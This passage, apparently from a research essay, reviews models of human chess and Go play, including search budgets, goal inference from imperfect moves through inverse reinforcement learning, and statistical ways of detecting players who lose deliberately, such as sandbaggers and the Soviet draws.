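P(move) = the sum over all budgets of P(budget) × P(move, given the reward function and that budget)

This is the same calculation as at the start of this section, where the two budgets were an early stop and a full search. The researchers adjust both the reward function and the distribution of budgets to make the observed moves as probable as possible. A single search of 100 steps also produces the results of every shorter search, so they don't need to run a slow separate search for each budget.

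The first test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and each model had to predict their next action:

| Model | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No search | 5% |
| Every agent searches 20 steps ahead | 16% |
| Boltzmann model | 20% |
| Hidden budgets | 44% |

The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model showed no significant difference between agents that looked one step ahead and agents that looked twenty, because its single parameter could not represent how far ahead they looked.

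With a score of 44%, the method still got more than half of the actions wrong. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas suggest that all of these errors came from the estimated rewards, since the budgets were right. But some must also be due to chance, because the simulated agents chose partly at random. The test also favoured the method, because the agents used the same search procedure that it assumed. The result shows that the method can work when its assumptions are true, but not whether they are true of people.

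### The budget model in chess

For chess, the researchers trained a small network on about 6 million Lichess moves to predict human moves and the results of games. They then added a tree search and fitted its budget on 50,000 moves by players in three rating groups, from 800–1000 to 2000–2200. The table shows accuracy on 12,040 other moves:

| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-move network alone | 42.06% |
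| The same search budget of 100 for everyone | 43.64% |
| Fitted weight on the network's predictions, by player's rating | 43.77% |
| Fitted budget, by player's rating | 44.17% |

The fitted budget was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the fitted weight, a difference of about 48 of the 12,040 moves. Adding a search with the same budget for everyone produced three-quarters of the improvement over the network alone. The fitted budget's lead was also small when the researchers grouped the moves by the opponent's rating (0.3 points) or by the time allowed (0.5 points).

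In the chess test, the budget model's main rival was also a search, with a fixed budget and an adjustable weight on human moves. Both models assumed that players look ahead, so the test didn't compare search with noise. The researchers did compare the budget model with the Boltzmann model in a language game, where one person describes a colour and another has to pick it out. The budget model scored 84.0% to the Boltzmann model's 83.9% when they grouped players by skill, and 82.7% to 83.5% when they grouped rounds by difficulty.

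The estimated chess budgets are more interesting than the model's accuracy because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The model was built without the assumption that stronger players think further ahead or that a longer game leaves more time to think.

The method can in principle infer a goal and a budget together, but in the chess test the researchers fitted only the budgets. They assumed that all the players wanted to win, and they used estimates of each position's value that they had already learned from human games.

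### Keeping a search close to human moves

The finding that search improves prediction seems to contradict the Maia results, in which adding a small search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. An earlier paper, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), resolves the conflict by showing that the effect of search depends on how far it is allowed to depart from what people usually play.

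The usual tree search starts with a network's predictions of which moves are promising. At each step, it examines the move with the highest sum of its estimated value so far and a bonus, which is larger for moves the network gives a higher probability. A setting, c, multiplies the bonus, so the search follows the network's predictions when c is very large and picks moves almost entirely by estimated value when c is close to zero.

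If the network is a human-move model, the search therefore looks for good moves but pays a penalty for choosing ones that people rarely play. In a related version of the method, which the researchers developed for the board game Diplomacy, the trade-off has a simple form. If each move has a fixed value, the best compromise is

P(move) ∝ human-move probability × exp(value ÷ λ)

where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty and ∝ means "in proportion to". If the human-move model gives every move the same probability, this becomes the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ.

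Suppose the human-move model assigns a 60% probability to a tempting mistake and 40% to the correct move, and the chance of winning is 0.4 after the mistake and 0.7 after the correct move. With λ at 0.5, the probability of the correct move rises from 40% to 55%. With λ at 0.1, it rises to 93%, and the player no longer resembles the people who fall for the mistake.

In chess, the researchers added a search of 50 steps to three of the original Maia networks. In Go, they used a network trained on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each version matched the human move:

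| Players predicted | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The last column reproduces the problem with Maia because the human-move model has too little influence there. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had used the settings of a standard engine, which is built to win. Search helps a little when human moves are given more weight.

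It helps more with stronger players. The best setting added 0.2 points at a rating of 1100, 0.5 at 1500 and 1.1 at 1900. The best value of c also fell as ratings rose, so stronger players responded more to small differences in value. The researchers think this is because stronger players plan more deeply. Allie's search fits the same pattern, since it improved predictions only for players rated 2300 and above.

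As with Allie, search improved playing strength much more than it improved the match with human moves. Some versions with search won more than 90% of their games against the network alone, while also matching more human moves. The lack of search is therefore a likely reason that models trained to imitate strong players tend to play worse than those players.

These small gains don't prove that people search in this way, because a search can also correct a weak network's errors. A stronger network may need less correction. Maia-3 predicts chess moves better than any of these models without searching. It may have learned to recognise, from the position alone, what players of each rating usually see and miss.

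### How far ahead people look

Simpler games make planning easier to study. In one version of four-in-a-row, two players place pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search model to people's moves in this game. According to *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (2024), the model fitted expert players well when it had a 1 in 636 chance of stopping after each step. The average search therefore lasted 636 steps. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) equates this to looking about five moves ahead.

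In this model, the same player sometimes searches for a long time and sometimes hardly at all. With a 1 in 636 chance of stopping at each step, about one search in ten ends within 67 steps. An expert would therefore occasionally make a beginner's mistake, even though their skill and goals hadn't changed. Mistakes in this model come from limited search, but they are also random because the length of each search is random.

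In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) asked whether people think longer when it is worth it. They used more than 12 million Lichess games, which record the time spent on each move. For each position, they had Stockfish choose a move after a very shallow search and again after a search to depth 15. They measured the benefit of thinking by how much the second choice improved on the first.

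Players spent more time in positions where the benefit of thinking was larger, so a search budget that varies with the position should describe people better than a fixed one. The relationship was stronger among better players, which suggests that skill includes knowing when to search as well as how. It also became stronger when the estimate of the benefit used only what the player could know before starting to think.

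Anderson and colleagues found that, in the endgames they studied, players who spent more time on a move blundered more often, even in the same position with the same amount of time left. This is probably because players who know the answer move at once, while those who are unsure stop to think and often remain unsure. A long think is therefore a sign that the player finds the position difficult, and it doesn't show that the thinking caused the mistake.

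Other evidence does show that players make better moves when they have more time. Russek and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this for both experts and novices. In Anderson and colleagues' three-minute games, the blunder rate was fairly flat while players had more than about 10 seconds left and rose sharply below that. So at least some mistakes happen because the player had to stop thinking too soon.

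### Does a fitted budget measure thought?

A budget of 100 in the chess model means 100 steps of a particular program's search, not that the player considered 100 positions. Planning depth also has no single definition, as *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* points out. That study used puzzles in which people collect gems along a path, and measured depth by how many gems a person had to plan for at once. A chess player may follow one line for eight moves and another for only one, so no single number describes how far ahead they looked.

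Search can also fail in ways other than ending early. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* divides looking ahead into thinking of candidate moves, imagining the replies, judging the resulting positions and choosing a move. A player may never think of the right move, or may reach the right position and misjudge it. A model whose only adjustable part is the search budget can represent both errors only as too little search.

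This is a particular problem for the finding that budgets rise with rating. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas used the same network to evaluate positions for every player. A player rated 2100 surely judges positions better than one rated 900, but the model can't represent better judgement directly, so it would have to treat at least some of it as extra search. Psychologists have long argued that chess skill depends on remembering familiar groups of pieces and the moves that suit them. Russek and colleagues note that some researchers think these memories also allow experts to search more deeply.

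The rise in budgets with the opponent's rating is weaker evidence than it looks, because online players mostly meet opponents of about their own strength. The rise with the time allowed is better evidence, since more time doesn't change what a player knows, though different people may prefer fast and slow games. The clearest test would be to give the same players different amounts of time in similar positions and check whether only their budgets changed.

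Researchers can also look for signs of planning in data other than people's choices. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* estimated how far ahead people planned a route by comparing their eye movements with the shortest paths through one, two, three or four goals. If eye movements at a chessboard ranked players in the same order as the fitted search budgets did, it would be harder to argue that the budgets only reflect players' ratings.

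Language models offer a more direct record of their search, because many write out their reasoning before they move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), researchers had 27 models play 1,404 games of four-in-a-row, reconstructed the tree of moves that each had considered, and judged the planning to be short-sighted. Researchers could test the budget method in a similar way, by fitting budgets to the moves alone and comparing them with the written searches.

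To judge a losing move, an observer may only need the model to give realistic probabilities for the mistakes that a player of a given strength would make in the time available, even if its budget isn't a literal count of thoughts. The chess results can't yet provide these probabilities for someone like Lee Sedol, because the researchers fitted budgets only for players rated 2200 or below.

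## Can the goal itself be recovered from imperfect play?

Most studies of human moves assume that people want to win and estimate how well they play, as Jacob and colleagues did when they fitted search budgets to chess moves. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of how to help chess players, sets the reward at 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss before analyzing any moves. Rawat and Rust (2026) use chess as their example of a task with a known reward in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring preferences.

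These studies show that an observer who knows the goal can estimate the player's limits, but not that an observer could infer the goal from the moves. A limited search of research preprints turned up no study that infers a hidden goal from chess moves. The search did not cover Go, so such a study may exist for that game.

Studies outside chess and Go come closer to recovering goals from imperfect decisions. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018) uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what motivates people in large, complex games, but it assumes that their actions maximise their reward. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) infers drivers' reward functions together with how deeply each driver reasons about the others. In the maze test described earlier, Jacob and colleagues also fitted goals and search budgets together, though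 only for simulated agents.

### Values learned from expert moves

Game programmers have used expert moves to train evaluation functions since the 1980s. An *evaluation function* scores each position so that a program can compare positions without playing to the end. Gerald Tesauro trained a backgammon network on expert decisions until the expert's move tended to score higher than the alternatives. Kunihito Hoki similarly tuned the evaluation function of Bonanza, his program for shogi (Japanese chess), so that its search would choose the moves that professionals had played. Bonanza won the world computer championship in 2006.

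This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which also looks for numbers that explain a person's choices. But an evaluation function mixes what players want with what they know. Players value a queen because it helps them win, not because having one is the goal of chess. If one player overrates knights and another doesn't, they will have different evaluation functions even though both want to win. The method also treats the expert's move as the right one, so if experts regularly make the same mistake, it ends up in the evaluation function as a preference.

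### Many goals for the same moves

To separate wants from knowledge, an observer has to divide the player into two parts. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call them the reward function and the *planner*, the process, perfect or flawed, that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

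p(R) = π

The observer can learn the policy π from behaviour but never sees the planner p or the reward function R. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof only needs a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Here are four accounts of one chess player who usually plays well and sometimes blunders:

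| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Tries to find the best move for winning, and makes mistakes |
| To lose | Tries to find the worst move for losing, and makes the same mistakes |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule that gives a move for every position |
| To make exactly these moves | Always does what they want |

The Boltzmann model can describe a player who wants to lose but tends to choose moves that help them win, absurd as that sounds. In the earlier three-move example, a player who wants to lose and has a β of −3 chooses each move with the same probability as a player who wants to win and has a β of 3. The formula multiplies β by the value of the move, so reversing the signs of both leaves the product unchanged. The earlier calculation could tell the two goals apart only because it assumed that β was positive.

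More games would not help distinguish the four accounts, because all four predict the same move in every position, including positions that nobody has reached yet. Mindermann and Armstrong already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, which is more than any number of games could provide.

Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too. Doubling every reward leaves the best choice unchanged, which Mindermann and Armstrong consider harmless because the person still prefers the same outcomes. But for a Boltzmann player, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. A player who cares half as much about winning therefore plays exactly like one who cares fully but chooses less reliably, with half the β.

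An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational person act in enough different environments. This can fail when the person may be irrational in unknown ways, because someone who consistently does the opposite of what they want will do so in every environment.

A machine meant to help a person can fall far short if it can't infer the person's goal. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an earlier theorem that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible. A chess program that couldn't determine whether its player wanted to win or lose could limit the shortfall by steering for a draw, which earns half the available reward under either goal.

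### Why the simplest account isn't enough

Preferring the simplest account of a player's moves does not rule out a player who follows a fixed rule and has no goal. A rule that covers every position on the board sounds much more complicated than wanting to win and making mistakes. But Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and by this measure the rule is not long. A program for the player who wants to win can calculate that player's move in any position. A few more lines turn it into a planner that makes those moves whatever the goal, and the reward can then be zero everywhere.

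The fixed rule is therefore at most slightly longer than the sensible account, and could be shorter if the moves can be generated more directly. The account in which the player wants to lose and does the opposite adds only two minus signs to the sensible one.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the fixed rule. They argue that a sensible account must specify how strong each bias is, that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that centuries of work have not produced a simple recipe. These arguments show that the sensible account is complicated, but not that anything shorter would generate the same behaviour. In chess the conjecture looks doubtful, because the shortest program that produces a strong player's moves may well include the definition of checkmate and a search for ways to reach it.

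Even if the conjecture is wrong, the sensible account has only a small advantage. Suppose each extra bit of program halves an account's prior probability. If the two minus signs add ten bits to the program, the account in which the player wants to lose and does the opposite starts out about a thousand times less likely than the one in which the player wants to win. But that number depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic search command finds the lowest value instead of the highest, the perverse account could be the shorter one, and we can't tell from the moves which language to use.

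### Which assumptions matter

The theorem assumes that the player's policy is deterministic, so the same position always leads to the same move. Real players vary their moves, but a fixed rule can just as easily assign probabilities to moves, and the example with β = −3 shows that the reversed goal still fits the player's behavior in that case. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, which only makes the observer's task easier.

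The theorem also allows any reward function, but chess is more restrictive. If the goal can depend only on the result of the game, we can rule out a player who wants to make exactly the observed moves, but not one who wants to lose or one who wants nothing.

The problem arises mainly because the planner is allowed to be anything. Requiring β to be positive rules out the perverse player, and requiring the planner to respond to the goal rules out the player with the fixed rule. Mindermann and Armstrong call such requirements *normative assumptions*, because they define what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't be learned from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about what others want, so people must share some of these assumptions. Asking players what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour and the observer has to assume they are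 honest.

The theorem gives no reason to doubt that Lee Sedol wanted to win, but it does mean that our confidence in this depends partly on what we already believe about people, however many of his games we study.

According to Rawat and Rust, economists who infer preferences from choices usually assume instead that people are rational, and explain apparently random choices by supposing that each person knows something the observer doesn't. That explanation is plausible for someone buying a car. But in chess the observer sees the whole board, so the missing information would have to be in the player's head, such as the lines they have calculated.

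Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains under each of the most common models of behaviour, and how far a person may depart from each model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Even a correct model may not be enough. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), they study people who weigh the near future too heavily to keep to their own plans, and find that behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough to identify the best policy for them. This probably matters less in chess, where the reward comes only at the end.

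### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from behaviour without listing its biases in advance. Because of the theorem, they still needed some assumption, and they tested two. The first was that the observer knows the person's goal in some tasks and that the person plans the same way in the others. In chess, the tasks with known goals could be tournament games. The second was that the person plans almost optimally.

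Simulated agents walked around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly and five had a bias. For example, one biased agent looked only a few steps ahead, and another gave in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. Each of the six also had a noisy version. A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and its rewards as input and producing a policy.

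When some goals were known, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 examples with their rewards. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the agent's behaviour in 1,000 other examples. When no goals were known, they first trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour.

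To score an inferred reward function, they calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it. This table averages their results separately for agents with and without noise:

| Method | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Assume the Boltzmann model | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% |
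| Learn the planner, starting from perfect planning | 87% | 86% |
| Learn the planner from a random start | 3% | 3% |
| Assume perfect planning, without a network | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner worked well for both groups, while each fixed assumption did badly on one of them. But for agents without noise, learning the planner did no better than assuming perfect planning, even though five of those six agents were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased agent often still reaches the best square, from which the observer can infer most of what matters about the goal.

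In the last row, an exact calculation replaces the network, raising the score for agents without noise to 96%. Shah and colleagues conclude that a network's planning errors hurt performance more than learning the bias helps. Their results support this only for agents without noise. For noisy agents, the exact calculation scored 48%, compared with 92% for the planner learned from known goals.

Without known goals or a near-optimal start, the learned planner recovered almost none of the reward. Yet it was the best at predicting what agents would do after the researchers moved the walls. It predicted 72% of the perfect agent's actions, compared with 64% for the same method with a near-optimal start. This is consistent with the theorem, since a wrong goal can fit the behaviour as well as the right one. The result is discouraging for the hope that a more accurate Maia will eventually reveal what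 players want.

Applying the method to chess would also mean assuming that players plan the same way when they are trying to lose as when they are trying to win, which is doubtful. A club player has learned from thousands of games which patterns tend to win, but has little practice at losing to someone who may also be playing badly.

### Goals from failed plans

Another approach is to describe the planner's limits in advance. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. Their simulated agent searches until it uses up a randomly chosen budget, then heads for a promising state it has found. It searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. An observer program keeps many guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan, and changes their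 weights after every action.

One of the tests is a maze with locked doors, three coloured gems and keys that work only once. In one run, the agent uses its first key to get closer to the blue gem without collecting two other keys it needs, and can then never reach the gem. This is much like a losing move, because no successful plan for getting the blue gem would include it. The program still infers the goal. It rejects the red gem when the agent walks past the door leading to it, and identifies the blue gem as the goal when the agent opens the first door on the way there.

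The researchers compared the program's guesses with those of eight people who watched ten runs. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for an observer using the Boltzmann model. In one run, the agent turned back to fetch a key it needed for the blue gem. People and the program switched their guesses to the blue gem, but the Boltzmann observer still gave the yellow one a high probability because it could treat the return journey as noise.

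The results for accuracy are less clear. Three-quarters of the way through a run, the program's top guess in the gem maze was right 74% of the time, while the Boltzmann observer did no better than chance, at 33%. But the Boltzmann observer had to calculate the value of actions across an enormous set of possible states, and didn't finish within the researchers' limit. When they gave it the states the agents would visit in advance, so that it could focus its calculations on those, its accuracy rose to 80%. Most of the program's advantage in accuracy therefore seems to come from needing less computation.

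The imperfect runs in this comparison also came from the planning model that the program assumed. To check whether this mattered, the researchers tested the program on runs by five people. In the gem maze, its top guess about the goal was right 79% of the time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid the problem in the theorem by assuming that the agent always searches towards its goal, even if it stops too soon. Their program also chooses from a list of 3 to 20 goals. A chess version might need only two, winning and losing, but it would have to model an opponent, which the puzzles don't have.

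### When a mistake reveals more than a good move

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that mistakes can make a person's goals easier to infer if the observer knows how the person goes wrong. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality and measured how much an observer with the correct model of the irrationality could learn about the reward function. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds could, at some strength, be more informative than perfect rationality. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that mistakes usually help.

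They also simulated a driver with one of four possible preferences about matters such as speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the preference, so the behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged in most cases but swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. The observer typically gave the true preference a probability of 25% for the farsighted driver, no better than a guess, and 50% for the shortsighted one (converted from the paper's logarithmic scores).

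In chess, too, a weaker player's choice can reveal something about the value of a draw that a perfect player's doesn't. Suppose a player can take a guaranteed draw or enter a complicated line that wins with perfect play. A draw is normally worth 0.5, but it might be worth 0.9 to a player who needs only half a point to secure first place in the tournament. A perfect player enters the line in either case. A player who would win from there 70% of the time, and otherwise lose, enters it if a draw is worth 0.5 but takes the draw if it is worth 0.9.

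But the observer has to know about the 70%. An observer who thought the player was perfect would conclude from the draw that the player preferred drawing to winning. Similarly, in simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer who wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model could infer a reward less accurate than their prior, so they would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

The model doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of irrationality but not its strength did much better than one who assumed the Boltzmann model. An observer who confused two forms of shortsightedness also did better. For chess, this suggests that a rough model of limited search could be more useful than a carefully fitted β, but all the evidence comes from simulated people.

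### A test with two kinds of chess

Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody can check an inferred goal against what a real person wants. Chess comes close to allowing such a check, because people also play a variant with the opposite aim. In antichess, or losing chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces or having no legal move left. A researcher could mix ordinary games with antichess games, hide the labels, and test whether a model can recover each player's goal and skill. The limited search mentioned earlier found no sign that anyone has tried this.

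Even with the labels hidden, a model could tell the two games apart by their rules without learning anything about goals. Antichess players must capture when they can, and the king is an ordinary piece that the opponent may take, so a position with a missing king must come from antichess. The researcher should therefore use only positions with both kings on the board, no check and no possible capture, where the rules allow nearly the same moves. Having players of both games continue from the same positions would be better still, since antichess games soon stop looking like ordinary chess.

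For each player, the model would compare two explanations, one that values moves with an ordinary chess engine and one that values them with an antichess engine, each with its own skill setting. The researcher could then check the inferred goal against the hidden label and the inferred skill against the player's rating in that game. Goal inference should be scored separately from move prediction, because Shah and colleagues found that the model that predicts best can infer the wrong goal.

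The test should be much easier with strong players. Suppose every position is like the earlier three-move example, the goals are exact opposites, and the observer knows β and starts with even odds. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about five moves on average with a β of 3, but about 360 with a β of 0.3, because someone who moves almost at random plays much the same way whatever the goal.

The same data could also demonstrate the theorem. If the researcher allowed β to be negative and used exactly opposite values for the two goals, both explanations would fit every game equally well, and the model would never get beyond even odds. Requiring β to be positive would remove the tie. The tie would only be approximate in real antichess, where the values aren't exact opposites because a player also has to force an unwilling opponent to capture.

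A harder version would not tell the model which goals are possible. In Go, the model might have to discover whether a player wants only to win or to win by as many points as possible. Moves like the ones AlphaGo made when it gave up points while ahead would be useful evidence.

Success with antichess would show that a method can distinguish between people who openly pursue opposite goals and have practised doing so. Unlike antichess players, someone who throws an ordinary game has a reason to disguise losing moves as honest mistakes.

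## How can a deliberate loss be told from an honest one?

Some players lose on purpose, usually for a goal beyond that single game. In *sandbagging*, a player loses games to lower their rating, so that they can later enter a tournament for weaker players and win a prize. The international chess federation's *Fair Play Regulations* (FIDE, 2024) count this as cheating.

In a fixed game, one player agrees to lose, often for money or to help the opponent. According to *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?*, after the 1962 Candidates tournament, which decided who would challenge for the world title, Fischer accused Viktor Korchnoi of deliberately losing to three other Soviet players. He also accused all four of arranging draws with each other.

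Other deliberate losses are meant kindly. A Go teacher may leave a weakness for a pupil to find, or let a mistake go unpunished, to help the pupil learn. A parent may let a child win so that the child keeps playing. Losing this way takes some skill. The father mentioned earlier had to make a mistake that his daughter could punish, so his best move depended on what she could see.

### The Soviet draws

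A quick draw gives each player half a point and a rest. In a long tournament where everyone plays everyone, a group of players can draw quickly with each other to save their energy for the rest of the field. Each member gives up some chance of beating the others in the group, but this makes it more likely that one of them will finish first.

Many Western players believed the Soviet grandmasters did this. At the 1952 Interzonal, a qualifying tournament for the Candidates, the five Soviet players drew all ten of their games with each other and took the top five places. *Calculating Collusion* (2010), a post on a chess history blog, notes that only one of the ten games lasted more than 22 moves.

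The strength of this evidence depends on how often such players would draw when playing honestly. If they drew 60% of their games and the games were independent, all ten would end in draws about 0.6% of the time. If they drew 80%, that would happen about 11% of the time.

Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, used the Soviet Union's own championships as a baseline for honest play. Soviet players had a reason to cooperate in international tournaments, where a foreigner might win, but not at home. Moul and Nye compared games from both kinds of event between 1940 and 1978. Earlier studies of tournaments had considered only wins and losses, so they extended the statistical model to include draws. The results fit an arrangement among the Soviet players to draw with each other in international tournaments, and didn't fit the hypothesis that they were competing.

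They then simulated the period's five main Candidates tournaments, all of which Soviet players had won. The simulated chance of such a sweep was 60% with collusion and 25% without it. The sweep is therefore weak evidence, only 2.4 times as likely with collusion as without. The evidence for collusion has to come from the draws, and the simulations estimate how much collusion helped. WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006) reports that an earlier version of the study put the chance of a sweep with collusion at more than 75%.

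*Calculating Collusion* objects to the ratings in that earlier version, which Jeff Sonas had calculated long after the games. They made the American Samuel Reshevsky the favourite for the 1953 Candidates tournament, ahead of Vasily Smyslov, although Smyslov had won four of their postwar games, drawn nine and lost none. Soviet and Western players seldom met, so their ratings may not have been on the same scale. This problem casts doubt on the study's estimate that collusion cut Reshevsky's chance of winning from 27% to 8%. It matters less for the draws between Soviet players, because analysing them doesn't require comparing Soviet ratings with Western ones.

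The blogger also criticises the researchers for leaving out games in which either player lacked a rating. Most of these games came from Soviet championships, and the blogger expects that stronger players won most of them. But leaving out decisive games would make draws look more common at home, so extra draws abroad would be harder to find. On this point, the omission seems to favour the Soviet players.

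Strong players from the same country may also draw often without any arrangement. One user in the forum discussion *Soviet Cheating in FIDE Competition* gives the example of three leading American grandmasters. The comparison with Soviet championships partly answers this objection, since the players knew each other just as well at home. But several players qualified from an Interzonal, so two leaders could both be content with a draw, while a national championship has only one title. This difference could lead to more draws abroad even if nobody had agreed to anything.

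Move quality would be little help in telling a prearranged draw from an honest one. Two players who repeat safe moves for 15 turns and then agree to a draw have made no blunder for an engine to find, and two tired players might do the same without having arranged anything.

### What federations and websites look for

FIDE has often investigated players for using computers, but it rarely punishes anyone for losing on purpose. Its ban on Li Haoyu in July 2025 was probably its first for sandbagging, according to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Bans Former Chinese Chess Prodigy For Sandbagging*. Li's rating had fallen by almost 400 points in a year, to 1979. In August 2024 he lost 13 games in a row over two tournaments. One of these games, against an opponent rated 1790, ended on move 40 in a position that looks equal.

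Chessdom's *Li Haoyu with a 6 months worldwide ban* (2025) reproduces the decision. The arbiter at the second tournament reported that only two of Li's opponents were rated higher than he was, and that he had plenty of time left in every game he lost. Li told investigators that he played quickly to put pressure on his opponents, and that he sometimes played badly. Two of the three panel members found this illogical, concluded "beyond any reasonable doubt" that he had lost on purpose, and banned him for six months.

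The third panel member, Khaled Arfa, would have acquitted Li. He argued that Li had not played competitively between 2012 and 2022, which could explain his poor results, and that nobody had solid evidence of his intentions. FIDE's statistical expert, Kenneth Regan, had called Li's performance "markedly weak" but warned that his model was not validated for unusually bad play. The panel set Regan's report aside because the investigators hadn't relied on it. Rediff's *FIDE Bans Chinese Chess Player For Sandbagging* (2025) adds that the decision doesn't name any event for weaker players that Li entered afterwards.

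If Li were as strong as his opponents and had a 40% chance of losing each game, he would lose 13 in a row about once in 150,000 attempts. But if he had become 400 points weaker than they were, he might lose each game 87% of the time, and all 13 about 16% of the time. The losing streak is strong evidence that he wasn't playing at his rated strength, but the results alone can't show whether he was unable or unwilling to.

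Two other facts slightly strengthen the case for a deliberate loss. Li beat a grandmaster rated 2575 when he returned in 2022, so a long absence doesn't easily explain his collapse two years later. His new rating was also just below 2000, the lower limit for the group he had played in, which gives him a possible motive. The unused time is harder to interpret, because a player who has lost interest also moves quickly. Together these facts make a deliberate loss plausible, but "beyond any reasonable doubt" seems too strong.

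Websites can look for patterns across many more games. Chess.com's help page, *What is a Sandbagger?*, describes players who resign several games in a row after a few moves. Some first give away their queen so that the loss looks like a blunder or a slip of the mouse. The page also advises users to check the recent losses of a player who does unusually well in a tournament. Chess.com's automated system warns suspected sandbaggers before closing their accounts, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*.

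Lichess' *Should I report this?* defines sandbagging more broadly, to include losing or drawing without making an effort. Lichess automatically warns people who lose several games after a few moves. In the forum post *But I'm NOT sandbagging, I naturally lose at rated matches!*, a player who kept receiving this warning insists that the losses were honest. Beginners can easily lose in a few moves, so a rule based on game length alone will sometimes flag honest players.

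India's federation has tried to remove the incentive instead, so it doesn't have to prove intent. According to the All India Chess Federation's *Fair Play Decision*, anyone who finishes first or second in a tournament with a rating limit can't enter another such tournament for a year. A player whose rating rises above a limit must also wait 36 months before entering an event below it, even if the rating falls again, so a sandbagger couldn't get back in sooner by losing games.

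### A test for thrown games

A human-move model can estimate how often honest players of a given strength make a losing move, but the observer has to assume how someone throwing the game would play. Suppose such a person would choose the move half the time. If 30% of honest players would choose it too, the move is only about 1.7 times as likely from someone throwing the game as from an honest player (0.5 ÷ 0.3). If only 0.5% of honest players would choose it, the move is 100 times as likely.

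The probability that someone throwing the game would play a given move is mostly a guess. The probability that an honest player would play it is estimated from data, but the estimate is least reliable for rare moves. Suppose someone throwing the game would play a certain move 50% of the time. If the model estimates that honest players choose it 0.5% of the time, but the true rate is 2%, then the move is 25 times as likely from someone throwing the game as from an honest player, not 100 times.

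The training data may also contain thrown games. Suppose someone threw 1 in every 1,000 games and, in a certain position, chose an absurd move half the time. The model would learn to give that move a probability of at least 0.05%, even if no honest player would make it. The most suspicious moves could then look more innocent than they are.

Another error is to search a finished game for its worst move and treat that move as if it were the only one. Suppose a game has 30 important decisions, and someone who wants to throw it picks one of them at random and plays normally at the rest. The chance that they would pick the decision where the suspicious move occurred is only 1 in 30. If the other moves were ordinary good ones, the ratio for the whole game is about 3.3, not 100.

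The same problem arises when someone searches a whole match for a strange pattern. Fischer claimed that Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had prearranged the games of their 1985 title match. Segal (2007) tested the claim statistically and found that its only published concrete basis was a run of particular moves. A long match contains so many possible patterns that, by chance, some will look unlikely.

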